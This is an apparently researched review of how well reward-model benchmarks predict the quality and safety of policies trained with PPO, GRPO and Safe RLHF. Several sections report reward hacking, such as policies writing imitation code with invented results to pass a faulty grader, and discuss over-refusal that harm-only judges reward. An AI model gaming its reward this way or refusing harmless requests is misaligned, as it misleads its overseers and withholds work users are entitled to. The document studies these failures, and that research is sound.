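For the best-of-N check, Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available language model fine-tuned on example answers, to write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. They also tried stronger language models, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference.

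A high correlation makes sense here, because both tasks require finding the best answer in a fixed set. None of the seven tests measured safety.

The PPO check used 17 reward models, with Tulu 3 8B SFT as the starting policy. The outcome was the average score on nine tests, on which the starting policy scored 54.1. The reward models fall into four groups:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
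|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and similar training prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Same model family, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

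The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were also the best three at best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy under PPO. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark.

Over all 17 reward models, benchmark score has a rank correlation of 0.79 with the best-of-16 result but about −0.04 with the PPO result. A different ranking statistic would probably not have predicted the PPO results much better, because even the best-of-16 results, which come from real answers by the starting policy, have a correlation of only 0.14 with them. Malik and colleagues also tested the 17 reward models on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE. Scores on all these benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.89 or above and predicted PPO results similarly poorly.

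The first of two problems was saturation. Among the nine good reward models that matched the policy, benchmark scores differed by 19 points and PPO results by 1.2, with no visible relation between them. The benchmark could only identify the very bad reward models. One that scored 21.9, slightly worse than chance, left the policy's performance unchanged. Another, which scored 6.1 because it was trained on reversed preferences, made the policy much worse.

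The other problem is a mismatch between reward model and policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT share a base model and differ only in later training, yet reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did badly at training Tulu. Reward models built on Tulu did somewhat worse when they were trained only on a different collection of prompts. Changing the KL penalty didn't close the gap for the mismatched reward models.

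Malik and colleagues don't establish why the match matters. The reward models built on Llama were excellent at choosing among answers that Tulu had already written, so the trouble probably begins when PPO moves the policy towards new kinds of answers. In a separate experiment, reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Measured by average inverse rank, which is similar to MRR, reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. Under PPO, such a preference might move the policy towards answers that resemble another model's without making them better.

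The same preference can distort a ranking test. If most of the preferred answers come from a Llama model, a reward model built on Llama gets a small advantage unrelated to how well it judges answers. Drawing the candidates from many language models, as RewardBench 2 does for most subsets, reduces this problem.

It is unclear how far the mismatch result generalises, because it comes from one policy and three reward models from a single family. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, a reward model built on InternLM2-7B, which comes from a different developer, produced the third-best of nine Llama policies. But that experiment used DPO on answers that Llama had written itself, so the policy never got a score for a new kind of answer. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers take the data and settings behind the reward model with the highest benchmark score and apply them to a model from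 their own policy's family, rather than simply download that reward model.

These 17 policies could also have provided much of the evidence needed to answer the question about safety. Two of the reward models used to train them, both built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, ranked the right answer first on 65% and 91% of the safety prompts. The policy trained with the 65% model scored slightly higher on average across the nine tests, 60.2 against 58.5. The paper reports only the averages, so it is unknown whether that policy was also more harmful. Running all 17 policies on a set of harmful and harmless requests would take very little compute compared with training them.

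### Newer checks

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) suggests that best-of-N and PPO can disagree for reasons other than a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. It compares several ways of training a reward model. The reward models all started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the policy was the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and a separate gold reward model measured quality. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model and two alternatives performed about equally well in best-of-N. Under PPO, the policies trained against the two alternatives soon got worse because they found ways to raise the reward model's score without improving their answers. All three reward models shared the same base model and were used with the same policy model, so model family can't explain the difference.

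*R-Align*, the source of the earlier example of two judges with similar accuracy and opposite training results, also reports correlations for a larger group of judges. It splits each RewardBench 2 prompt into three pairs and leaves out the ties subset, so it measures pairwise accuracy. The correlation between this accuracy and the trained policies' average performance was 0.38, compared with 0.22 for accuracy on PPE's human preference pairs.

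Those low figures seem to come mostly from one judge, RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed. Recalculating the correlations from the paper's scores for the other six policies gives 0.66 for RewardBench 2 and 0.65 for PPE. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide when training went normally, but it did not predict the collapse, the event a developer would most want to foresee.

A stricter score, which counts a verdict as correct only if the judge's stated reason also matches a reference explanation, did much better. Its correlations with policy performance were 0.92 on RewardBench 2 and 0.96 on PPE. On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 37% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B, the judge whose policy kept improving. In one example, a user's presentation has gone badly, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer but does so because it has bullet points. A policy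 trained against such a judge could learn to write bullet points. Neither MRR nor first-place accuracy can detect this fault, because the ranking is the same whether or not the reason is sound. They would also miss it in a safety judge that prefers refusals because they are short.

New benchmarks have not solved the problem either. Ma and colleagues' benchmark of personal preferences predicted results better than older ones did, but the rank correlations were only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six reward models, even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been significant. The choice of test prompts probably matters too. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted training results much less well than accuracy on prompts from the training set.

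## Scoring harmlessness separately: MRMBench and SAFER

Most of the benchmark scores in the last section average over many kinds of prompt. A score for safety alone might better predict how safe a policy is after training, but few experiments have compared the two kinds of score. Wen and colleagues compared prompt categories, but their comparison couldn't settle the question because their reward models differed only in label noise.

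In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used their benchmark, MRMBench, to score reward models separately on harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They tested whether each score predicts the matching quality in a trained policy.

### Probing for harmlessness

A reward model first turns the prompt and answer into a long vector of numbers, h. Its last layer then reduces the vector to a score:

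r = h · w

where w is a list of weights. MRMBench sets w aside, keeps the rest of the reward model fixed, and trains a simple classifier to predict a label from h. Such a classifier is called a probe. For harmlessness, the labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that grades the harm in each answer from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The easy version of the test has two classes, harmful and harmless. The hard version adds a class for minor harm. The probe trains on about 12,000 answers, and its accuracy on another 1,000 is the reward model's harmlessness score.

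A reward model can do well on this probe and badly on a ranking test. Suppose h has two numbers, one for how harmful an answer is and one for how well written it is. A clumsy refusal has h = (0, 1) and a fluent set of bomb-making instructions has h = (1, 3). With w = (−5, 1), the refusal scores 1 and the instructions score −2. With w = (0, 1), the refusal scores 1 and the instructions score 3. The probe identifies the harmful answer equally well in both cases because it never uses w, so a ranking test is needed to check whether the score depends on harmfulness.

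In the published results, the reward models FsfairX and ArmoRM have identical accuracies on all six dimensions of the hard version. This is most likely because they share the same underlying network and differ only in how they turn h into a score.

Low probe scores can be misleading too. Three reward models score exactly 54.5% on the easy harmlessness test. That is probably the share of the larger class, which would mean the probe gave every answer the same label. The probe is trained for fewer than 100 updates, so it may not have had time to learn from those models' vectors.

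### Ten reward models and a win rate

To test whether probe accuracy predicts anything, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, five from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Within each group, the amount of preference data ranged from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. They then used PPO to train the same policy, a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on example answers, against each reward model, with the same training data and settings each time.

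To test harmlessness, the researchers had the trained policy and the starting policy answer prompts from XSTest. GPT-4 picked the answer with less harmful content, then judged the pair again in the opposite order. The researchers discarded the prompts on which the two verdicts disagreed and calculated the trained policy's win rate on the rest. As in Liu and colleagues' study, the win rate does not show how many answers were harmful.

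The win rate may favour over-refusal, because many XSTest prompts are harmless requests. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so judging only on harm gives no reason to mark it down.

On each of the six dimensions, probe accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with the win rate. The team's shorter conference paper, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), also titled *Probing Preference Representations*, reports the same result. With ten reward models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.95. Even that interval assumes the models are independent, but they come from two families, and the models within each family differ only in their training data.

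More data and a larger starting model probably improve a reward model on every dimension. If so, probe accuracy for coherence might predict the harmlessness win rate as well as probe accuracy for harmlessness does. Huo and colleagues had the numbers needed to check this, but they report only the correlations between matching dimensions. The experiment therefore can't show that a harmlessness score predicts harmlessness better than an overall score does.

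They did compare MRMBench with ordinary benchmarks, using the policies' win rate on general prompts as the outcome:

| Benchmark | Correlation with general win rate | 95% interval for ten models |
|---|---|---|
| MRMBench, average of six dimensions | 0.89 | 0.59 to 0.97 |
| RM-Bench | 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.95 |
| RewardBench | 0.34 | −0.37 to 0.80 |

MRMBench did better, but the intervals overlap a lot and the outcome measured was not safety. The researchers also had people repeat some of GPT-4's judgements of coherence, complexity and verbosity, with similar results. They did not do this for harmlessness, so those verdicts come from GPT-4 alone.

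### Changing safety and little else

A better test of a safety score would use reward models that differ in how well they judge safety but are otherwise about equally good. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) built such models in *SAFER* while studying which parts of a reward model respond to safety and which training data produced those parts.

They started with two small reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets. They examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal vectors in a form people can interpret. A single number in such a vector rarely means anything by itself. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each vector x by adding up a few of them:

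x ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z_Mf_M

Here f₁ to f_M are the features, b is a constant vector, and each z is the strength of one feature. In this study the dictionary had 16,384 features, and at most 64 could be active at once. Because so few are active, each feature tends to respond to a recognisable topic or behaviour.

To find the features related to safety, Shi and colleagues compared how active each one was in preferred and rejected answers:

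s = (a⁺ − a⁻) / (a⁺ + a⁻ + C)

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the feature's total activity in preferred and rejected answers, and C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. A feature with totals of 300 and 100 has an s of 0.4 if C is 100. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest differences for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that got the top rating. One responds to refusals to give illegal guidance and another to insults. Not every label is convincing. A feature that the paper lists as unsafe responds, by its own description, to text about avoiding violence.

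A small intervention suggests that the reward model's score depends on at least one of these features, which a probe can't establish. The researchers took a feature associated with refusing harmful requests and multiplied its strength by five. The preferred answers' scores rose by an average of 1.04 on 20 safety pairs and 0.02 on 20 ordinary chat pairs. But ranking depends on the gap between the two answers' scores, and the paper reports how the rejected answer's score changed for only one pair, where it stayed the same.

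Shi and colleagues then used the 32 features to choose which preference pairs to alter or remove, and trained new reward models on the changed data. Altering a small share of the pairs lowered accuracy on RewardBench's safety prompts by around 20 points, while accuracy on its chat prompts stayed near 90%. Altering the same number of randomly chosen pairs barely affected safety accuracy. Random label noise, which Wen and colleagues studied, is therefore a poor approximation of a fault concentrated in the safety data.

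Removing pairs that the features marked as unhelpful for safety raised safety accuracy by one or two points. This gain is much less certain, because removing pairs at random changed the score by up to about a point, and the paper reports the same setting as 93.4% in one table and 92.9% in another.

The removal method could also encourage over-refusal. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The preferred answer gives writing advice and the rejected answer refuses. A reward model can learn from this pair not to reward needless refusals, yet the pair gets a negative value on a feature for avoiding harmful stereotypes. If such pairs get negative values on enough features, the method will remove them. The study reports a single safety score, so it isn't clear whether over-refusal increased.

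Shi and colleagues retrained the reward models and scored them on RewardBench, and found that safety accuracy can fall sharply while chat accuracy holds steady. They didn't train any policies, so how much a policy's behaviour would have changed is unknown.

Averaging over mixed prompts can hide such a collapse. Suppose that one test prompt in ten is about safety and the rest are chat, and that accuracy falls from 92% to 72% on safety while rising from 89% to 91% on chat, roughly the largest change in the smaller model. Overall accuracy then falls only from 89.3% to 89.1%. With two candidates per prompt, MRR drops from 0.96 to 0.86 on the safety prompts but by only 0.001 over all prompts.

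### Uneven safety among strong reward models

SAFER's reward models are artificial, but Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Misaligned by Reward*, looked for similar gaps in reward models that people use. They turned existing datasets on safety, morality, ethics and social bias into pairs of answers and counted how often each reward model preferred the better one. The first version of the paper covered five reward models and two chat models used as reward models. A later version, with a new title, covers 27 models.

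The most extreme result, from the first version, is that Beaver-7B preferred the safe answer in only 14% of safety pairs but scored highest of the seven on moral stories, at 70%. Beaver comes from a project that trained separate models for helpfulness and harm, so this one may not have been meant to judge safety by itself. A developer who used it alone would still reward unsafe answers.

The later version examines five stronger reward models. They preferred the safe answer in 84–92% of pairs and the moral action in 88–95%. They scored only 70–75% on ethics, partly because of how the test was worded. Rewording the prompt for the part on utilitarianism raised accuracy there from 42–59% to 69–79%. A low score on a ranking test can therefore mean that the prompt is unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

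Across the 24 models with a published RewardBench score, that score had a rank correlation of 0.67 with accuracy on the safety pairs. Some of this correlation is expected, because safety is one of the four sections that RewardBench averages. The overall score is still a reasonable way to rule out bad reward models, but it is far less useful for choosing among good ones. For the eight models that scored above 84 on RewardBench, the paper's figures give a rank correlation of only 0.16 with safety accuracy. The sample is small, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation, but a developer choosing a reward model faces this same narrow range. RMB's separate harmlessness scores showed a similar pattern.

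Nine of the 27 models also appear in MRMBench, so their probe accuracy can be set beside their preferences (all figures in percent):

| Reward model | RewardBench, overall | Prefers the safe answer | Harmlessness probe, easy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 94.0 | 88.3 | 87.2 |
| Skywork-8B | 92.8 | 92.2 | 89.0 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5 | 84.8 | 83.2 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 89.7 | 77.7 | 89.2 |
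| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 84.7 | 89.9 | 73.5 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2 | 84.0 | 82.2 |
| Tulu-2.5-13B-mix | 81.3 | 64.1 | 80.4 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 77.4 | 48.9 | 80.2 |
| UltraRM-13B | 69.9 | 31.9 | 54.5 |

The probe detects harmfulness about equally well in Tulu-2-DPO-13B and Eurus-RM-7B, but Eurus scores the safe answer higher in 84% of pairs, while Tulu does no better than chance. Tulu is a DPO policy used as a reward model, so it has no layer trained to score answers. BTRM-Qwen2-7B has a weak probe result but one of the best records on the safety pairs.

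Over these nine models, the preference for safe answers has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the overall RewardBench score and 0.47 with the harmlessness probe. The gap could be due to chance. The two safety datasets also differ, and RewardBench has an advantage because it tests preferences between pairs of answers, as Ghazaryan and Dönmez do. Still, the gap suggests that restricting a score to safety doesn't help much if the score measures the wrong thing.

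### Averages within safety

Averaging can also hide problems within a single topic. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested for stereotypes by giving reward models a sentence about a person and two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Skywork-8B chose the stereotype in 51% of all pairs, which looks nearly neutral because biases in opposite directions cancelled out. It chose the stereotype in 64% of the pairs about gender and 58% of those about professions, but in only 43% of those about race and 40% of those about religion.

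A low rate of stereotyping isn't necessarily good either. OffsetBias-8B favours continuations that contradict stereotypes, but when the alternative to a stereotype was an irrelevant sentence, it chose the irrelevant sentence in 69% of pairs. Those choices would count as successes under a single score for avoiding stereotypes, but they resemble over-refusal because the reward model avoids one fault by preferring useless answers.

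Results on the safety pairs varied by type of harm. Skywork-8B preferred the safe answer in 96% of pairs about dangerous or private information and 86% of pairs about discrimination. Discrimination was the weakest category for four of the five models the researchers studied closely.

Neither Shi and colleagues nor Ghazaryan and Dönmez trained any policies, so no experiment in this section shows that a safety score predicts safe behaviour better than an overall score does. There is a more modest case for reporting results on safety prompts separately: an overall score can stay the same while safety gets much worse, and developers can split the results they already have without collecting more.

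Scoring harmlessness separately requires enough safety prompts. If a test of 1,000 prompts includes 100 about safety, an accuracy of 92% on those has a standard error of 2.7 points, so a real drop of five points could easily be mistaken for noise. With 1,000 safety prompts, the standard error is 0.9 points. Splitting the safety results by type of harm requires several hundred prompts for each type.

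## Why some ranking errors matter more than others in training

When a reward model ranks the preferred answer second, the reciprocal rank is 0.5 no matter which answer came first, but the effect on training can vary greatly depending on that answer. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues at Princeton analyse how different scoring errors change a policy during training, and find that some hardly matter, some do damage, and some make training faster. Their theory is about the average quality of a policy's answers, so it may not apply to safety.

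### Which answers gain probability

The theory covers a single prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. The policy has a number for each answer, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

π(y) = exp(logit of y) / (sum of exp(logit) over all answers)

Training adjusts the logits in tiny steps to raise the average score. PPO and GRPO estimate the direction of each step from a few sampled answers, but the theory assumes the exact direction, calculated over all possible answers. In the simplest case, where the answers have nothing in common, each logit changes at the rate

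push = π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where r(y) is the reward model's score and V is the average score of the policy's current answers. The difference r(y) − V is the answer's advantage. An answer that scores above average gets a positive push, but the push is small if the policy rarely writes that answer.

This example uses the values from one of the researchers' simulations. It assumes at first that the reward model makes no mistakes, so each score equals the answer's true quality.

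| Answer | Probability | Score | Push | Probability at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | Falls slightly |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | Rises |
| Each of three bad answers | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | Falls |

The average score is 0, so each answer's advantage equals its score. The mediocre answer gets eight times the push of the best one because the policy writes it ten times as often. Since probabilities add up to 1, an answer becomes more likely only if its push exceeds the average push over the policy's answers, which is 0.135. The best answer's push is 0.05, so its probability falls at first, although it has the highest score.

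As training continues, the mediocre answer's probability passes 90% and the best answer's drops below 2%. Training then nearly stops, because almost every answer the policy writes has the same score, which makes the advantages close to zero.

### Errors that change little

Suppose the reward model scores one of the bad answers −0.2 instead of −1. The policy's average score is then 0.12, so the answer is still below average and loses probability. In this idealised form of training the average never falls, so an answer that starts below it stays below it. Shang and colleagues call such errors benign.

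There are exceptions. If the reward model gives the best answer a score below the average, training pushes that answer's probability toward zero instead of raising it. In a real language model, answers share weights, so a low-scoring answer that resembles high-scoring ones can become more likely along with them.

Errors on very rare answers are also benign, at least for a while. Suppose the example had a sixth answer, a bad one that the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model gave it the top score of 1.1. Its push would be about 0.0001, far smaller than the mediocre answer's 0.40. The researchers prove that if the wrongly scored answers are rare enough, then for a limited training time the policy stays close to the one that correct scores would have produced.

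For each extra unit of training time, the proof requires the wrongly scored answers to be about 22,000 times rarer, and one unit only raises the mediocre answer's probability from 50% to 62%. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that the policy eventually moves to the overrated answer, which has the highest score. Best-of-N sampling lacks this temporary protection, because it returns the overrated answer whenever that answer is among the N samples.

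### Errors that help

If the reward model instead scores the mediocre answer −1, the same as the bad ones, the average score drops to −0.9 and only the best answer scores above it. The best answer's push rises from 0.05 to 0.095 while every other push is negative, so the policy moves towards the best answer without stalling at the mediocre one.

The main theorem compares how long the policy takes to get close to the best possible quality with and without this error. If the best answer starts with probability p, the time is at least proportional to p^(−14/13) with correct scores and at most proportional to 1/p with the error. The difference between the two times grows without limit as p shrinks.

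The guaranteed ratio grows much more slowly. Making the best answer a million times rarer increases the guaranteed ratio only about threefold, although the real ratio could be larger. The theorem's conditions are also narrower than those in the simulations. With a mediocre score of 0.8, the bad answers must start with a combined probability of 4% to 8%, compared with 35% to 45% in the simulations.

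The error also makes bad answers more likely at the beginning of training. They gain some of the probability that the mediocre answer loses, so their combined share rises from 45% to about 47% before it falls. With correct scores, their share falls from the start.

Whether underrating the mediocre answer helps depends on how similar it is to the best one. If making one more likely makes the other less likely, a good score for the mediocre answer delays training even more and can keep the policy from ever reaching the best answer. If the two are very similar, a good score for the mediocre answer also makes the best one more likely, and underrating the mediocre answer can permanently prevent the policy from reaching the best one. A curt refusal and an ideal refusal are probably similar in this sense, so a reward model that punishes curt refusals harshly might discourage good ones as well.

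The researchers also tested the idea on real language models. They added two instructions to each prompt, such as starting with a verb or including exactly 13 numbers, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction the answer followed, and the other gave a full point only if it followed both.

When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one. The all-or-nothing reward taught the model both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. With some other pairs of instructions, half points worked well despite a large initial difference.

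Safety training can have the same structure. A bare refusal of a dual-use request is safe but unhelpful, so it meets one of two requirements. If it earns half the reward and the policy already refuses often, training could plausibly stall at bare refusals. OpenAI's reward function for GPT-5 multiplies safety by helpfulness, which gives a bare refusal very little reward. Nobody seems to have tested whether this prevents stalling.

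### Errors that harm

The most familiar harmful error is giving a bad answer the highest score, which can lead to overoptimisation. Shang and colleagues describe a less obvious one. If the answer scored 0.8 in the table were as bad as the others, with a true quality of −1, the reward model's scores would not change. Training would go exactly as before, and the bad answer's probability would pass 90%.

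The reward model ranks the best answer first throughout, so the reciprocal rank and first-place accuracy on this prompt are both 1. Neither statistic depends on how much lower the other answers score or how often the policy writes them.

The next table shows how little the reciprocal rank reveals about an error's effect. The reward model ranks all the answers in the example, and makes one mistake in each row:

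| Mistake | Answer's probability | Reciprocal rank | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the mediocre answer −1 | 0.50 | 1 | The policy reaches the best answer sooner |
| Scores a common bad answer 0.8 | 0.50 | 1 | The policy stalls at a bad answer |
| Scores a rare bad answer 1.1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | Almost none for a limited time |
| Scores a fairly common bad answer 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.5 | The bad answer gains probability at once |
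| Scores the mediocre answer 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | The policy settles for the mediocre answer |

The same drop from first to second place can therefore be nearly harmless or serious, and two of the mistakes don't lower the reciprocal rank.

The effect of this error on the reciprocal rank also depends on which candidates are in the test. If the test contains only the mediocre answer and the three bad ones, the mediocre answer is the preferred one. Scoring it −1 then produces a four-way tie, and the reciprocal rank falls from 1 to the chance level of 0.52. The same error speeds up training and doesn't change the reciprocal rank in the other test.

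### Harm-aware accuracy

To apply the theory, Shang and colleagues changed the usual definition of accuracy. Ordinary accuracy requires the preferred answer to outscore every rejected one. Harm-aware accuracy also accepts the result if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt. In symbols, an example counts as correct if

highest score of a rejected answer < max(score of the preferred answer, V̄)

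where V̄ is the average score of ten answers sampled from the policy. Suppose the preferred answer scores −0.5, the rejected one −0.2, and the policy's own answers average 0. Ordinary accuracy counts an error. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would make both answers less likely.

A weighted version of each measure gives more weight to examples whose answers the policy is likely to write. It adjusts the probabilities for length, because the policy is extremely unlikely to produce any particular long text word for word.

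Reciprocal rank could easily be corrected in the same way, by ignoring candidates that score below the policy's average when counting how many outrank the preferred answer. On answer pairs, MRR and accuracy put reward models in the same order with or without the correction, so the rank correlations for accuracy also apply to MRR.

### Thirteen reward models and four policies

The researchers trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. They used prompts from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and trained with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. They used ArmoRM as the gold reward model, both to determine which answer in each test pair was better and to measure how much each policy improved.

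The figures below are Spearman correlations between each measure and the improvement, calculated from the published results. The percentage in brackets is the regret, the share of the largest available improvement that a developer would lose by choosing the reward model that scores highest on that measure.

| Measure | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.13 (26%) | −0.12 (18%) | −0.21 (16%) | 0.34 (3%) |
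| Harm-aware accuracy | 0.29 (0%) | 0.4 (0%) | −0.19 (22%) | 0.34 (3%) |
| Weighted accuracy | 0.10 (26%) | 0.02 (18%) | −0.07 (16%) | 0.29 (3%) |
| Weighted harm-aware accuracy | 0.30 (0%) | 0.33 (0%) | 0.12 (16%) | 0.29 (3%) |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | −0.24 (28%) | −0.40 (24%) | −0.89 (25%) | 0.18 (6%) |

The first four rows use 500 prompts from the training set, each with two answers. Harm-aware accuracy did better than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama policies, but the correlations barely changed for the other two. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these four measures came close.

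The perfect regret figures for Llama are also fragile. The reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy was the best one for both policies, but it led the runner-up by two prompts out of 500 for the 3B policy and four for the 1B policy.

The correction raised the reward models' accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points for Qwen, compared with 5 to 11 points for the larger Llama. The Qwen policy was a base model, not trained to follow instructions, so its answers probably scored too low for many rejected answers to fall below their average. Whether an error is benign therefore depends on the policy, and the same error can become benign as the policy improves.

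The same reward model can improve one policy and harm another. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward had an accuracy of 0.828 on the training prompts, equivalent to an MRR of 0.914. Of the 13 reward models, it improved OLMo the most and the larger Llama the least. It made Qwen and the smaller Llama much worse. When a GPT model compared the smaller Llama's answers from before and after training, it preferred the trained version's answers less than 1% of the time.

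Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this. For the smaller Llama, InternLM2 scored 0.850, the same as a Skywork reward model that improved the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that different starting policies can need different reward models, because the same reward model may give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. But that result is about the speed of training, so it can't explain why a policy got worse.

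Correlations were much higher in one additional experiment, where a Skywork model replaced ArmoRM as the gold reward model for the smaller Llama. Accuracy correlated with improvement at 0.76, and harm-aware accuracy at 0.89. However, five of the 13 reward models came from the same Skywork series as the gold model, and they produced the five best policies. Without them, the correlations fall to 0.50 and 0.67, with only eight reward models left.

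### Prompts that differ from the training prompts

For all four policies, accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results of training less well than accuracy on the training prompts did. For OLMo the relationship was strongly negative, so reward models that did better on the benchmark tended to produce worse policies.

The researchers left out the ties subset, so they measured first-place accuracy. The reward models' accuracies ranged from 0.39 to 0.74, a range wide enough that mean reciprocal rank would probably have given a similar result.

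The reward model that scored highest on the benchmark was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It gave OLMo the smallest improvement of the 13, which fits the mismatch between reward model and policy that Malik and colleagues found. But it also came second to last for the smaller Llama, so a mismatch can't be the whole explanation. Shang and colleagues blame the difference between the benchmark's prompts and the training prompts.

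This matters for safety benchmarks because their prompts usually differ from the ones developers train on. A ranking score on harmful prompts may be a poor predictor of the results of training on mostly ordinary requests. The experiment can't show whether this is true, because it didn't measure safety and its gold reward model passed only half of RMB's harmlessness lists.

### A test with arithmetic

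Training on arithmetic, where the correct answer is known, provides independent evidence that the kind of error matters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the researchers built errors into the program. When the program had no errors, training raised the share of sums the models solved from about 20% to about 90%.

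Rejecting correct answers mostly delayed training. Even when the program rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to reply in Chinese and still improved.

Rewarding wrong answers was more harmful. When the program accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of mostly correct calculations and stopped improving too early. When it accepted anything containing "python", they wrote imitation code followed by an invented result, and performance fell to nearly zero.

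Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start and whether it tends to accompany correct answers. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common phrases led to collapse if they tended to accompany wrong answers and to a plateau if they tended to accompany right ones. Rare phrases that accompanied wrong answers became rarer still, as the theory of benign errors suggests. But rare phrases that accompanied right answers often spread, and then training levelled off.

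The initial error rate was a poor guide to how training would turn out. In one experiment, the program accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one. When the researchers narrowed this range to one side of the correct answer, the program made fewer mistakes at the start but training produced worse results, apparently because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate. Training could collapse even when the program wrongly accepted very few answers at the start.

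A ranking test on the starting policy's answers would share this weakness, because it measures how the reward model scores the answers the policy gives now, while the damage comes from answers the policy learns to give later. Real language models also generalise across prompts. Writing imitation code works on every sum, so its influence adds up over all the prompts, whereas each of the theory's rare answers belongs to a single prompt.

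Using a perfect program to assign rewards at one training step in ten mostly repaired the plateaus, but preventing a collapse took one step in two. For safety, this suggests that a small amount of reliable feedback may be enough to correct some reward errors but not the worst ones.

### Rare harm and averages

None of these experiments tested whether a benign error is also benign for safety. It may not be, because a policy can have good average quality and still occasionally do serious harm. Suppose one policy gives 999 answers with a quality of 0.8 and one with a quality of −1, while another gives 1,000 answers with a quality of 0.79. The first policy has the higher average, 0.798, but the second is safer.

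Safe RLHF, a common method, has this problem. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then limits the policy's average cost. Later methods, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), replace this limit with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs. Another option is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the average over the worst fraction of answers.

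Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, using Qwen2.5-3B and the same reward and cost models. They trained one policy with Safe RLHF and others with limits that gave more weight to the highest-cost answers. The CVaR policy had a higher average cost than the Safe RLHF policy but lower costs among its worst answers. It also gave more safe answers according to the cost model, 97% against 93%, so choosing by average cost would have favoured the less safe policy.

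The advantage was much less clear on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR policy's answer less harmful in 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 25%, with ties in the rest. The win rate varied by about eight points between training runs, so this four-point difference could easily be noise. Some other versions that emphasised the worst answers led by about eight to ten points.

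Chittepu and colleagues changed the training objective, not the reward model's mistakes. They showed that average and worst-case behaviour can diverge, but the link to ranking errors is an inference. The following points, which apply the theory to harmful answers, are also inferences.

An error can be benign on average and still slow the removal of harmful answers. In the earlier example, a bad answer scored −0.2 instead of −1 still loses probability, but at first only about 57% as fast. If training stops before the answer disappears, the policy will give it more often than it would have with correct scores. This may barely affect average quality, but safety tests measure how often the policy gives harmful answers.

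If a policy gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, training hardly changes that answer's probability, whether or not the reward model scores it correctly. A scoring error therefore makes little difference to training, but the policy would still give about 100 harmful answers in a million attempts.

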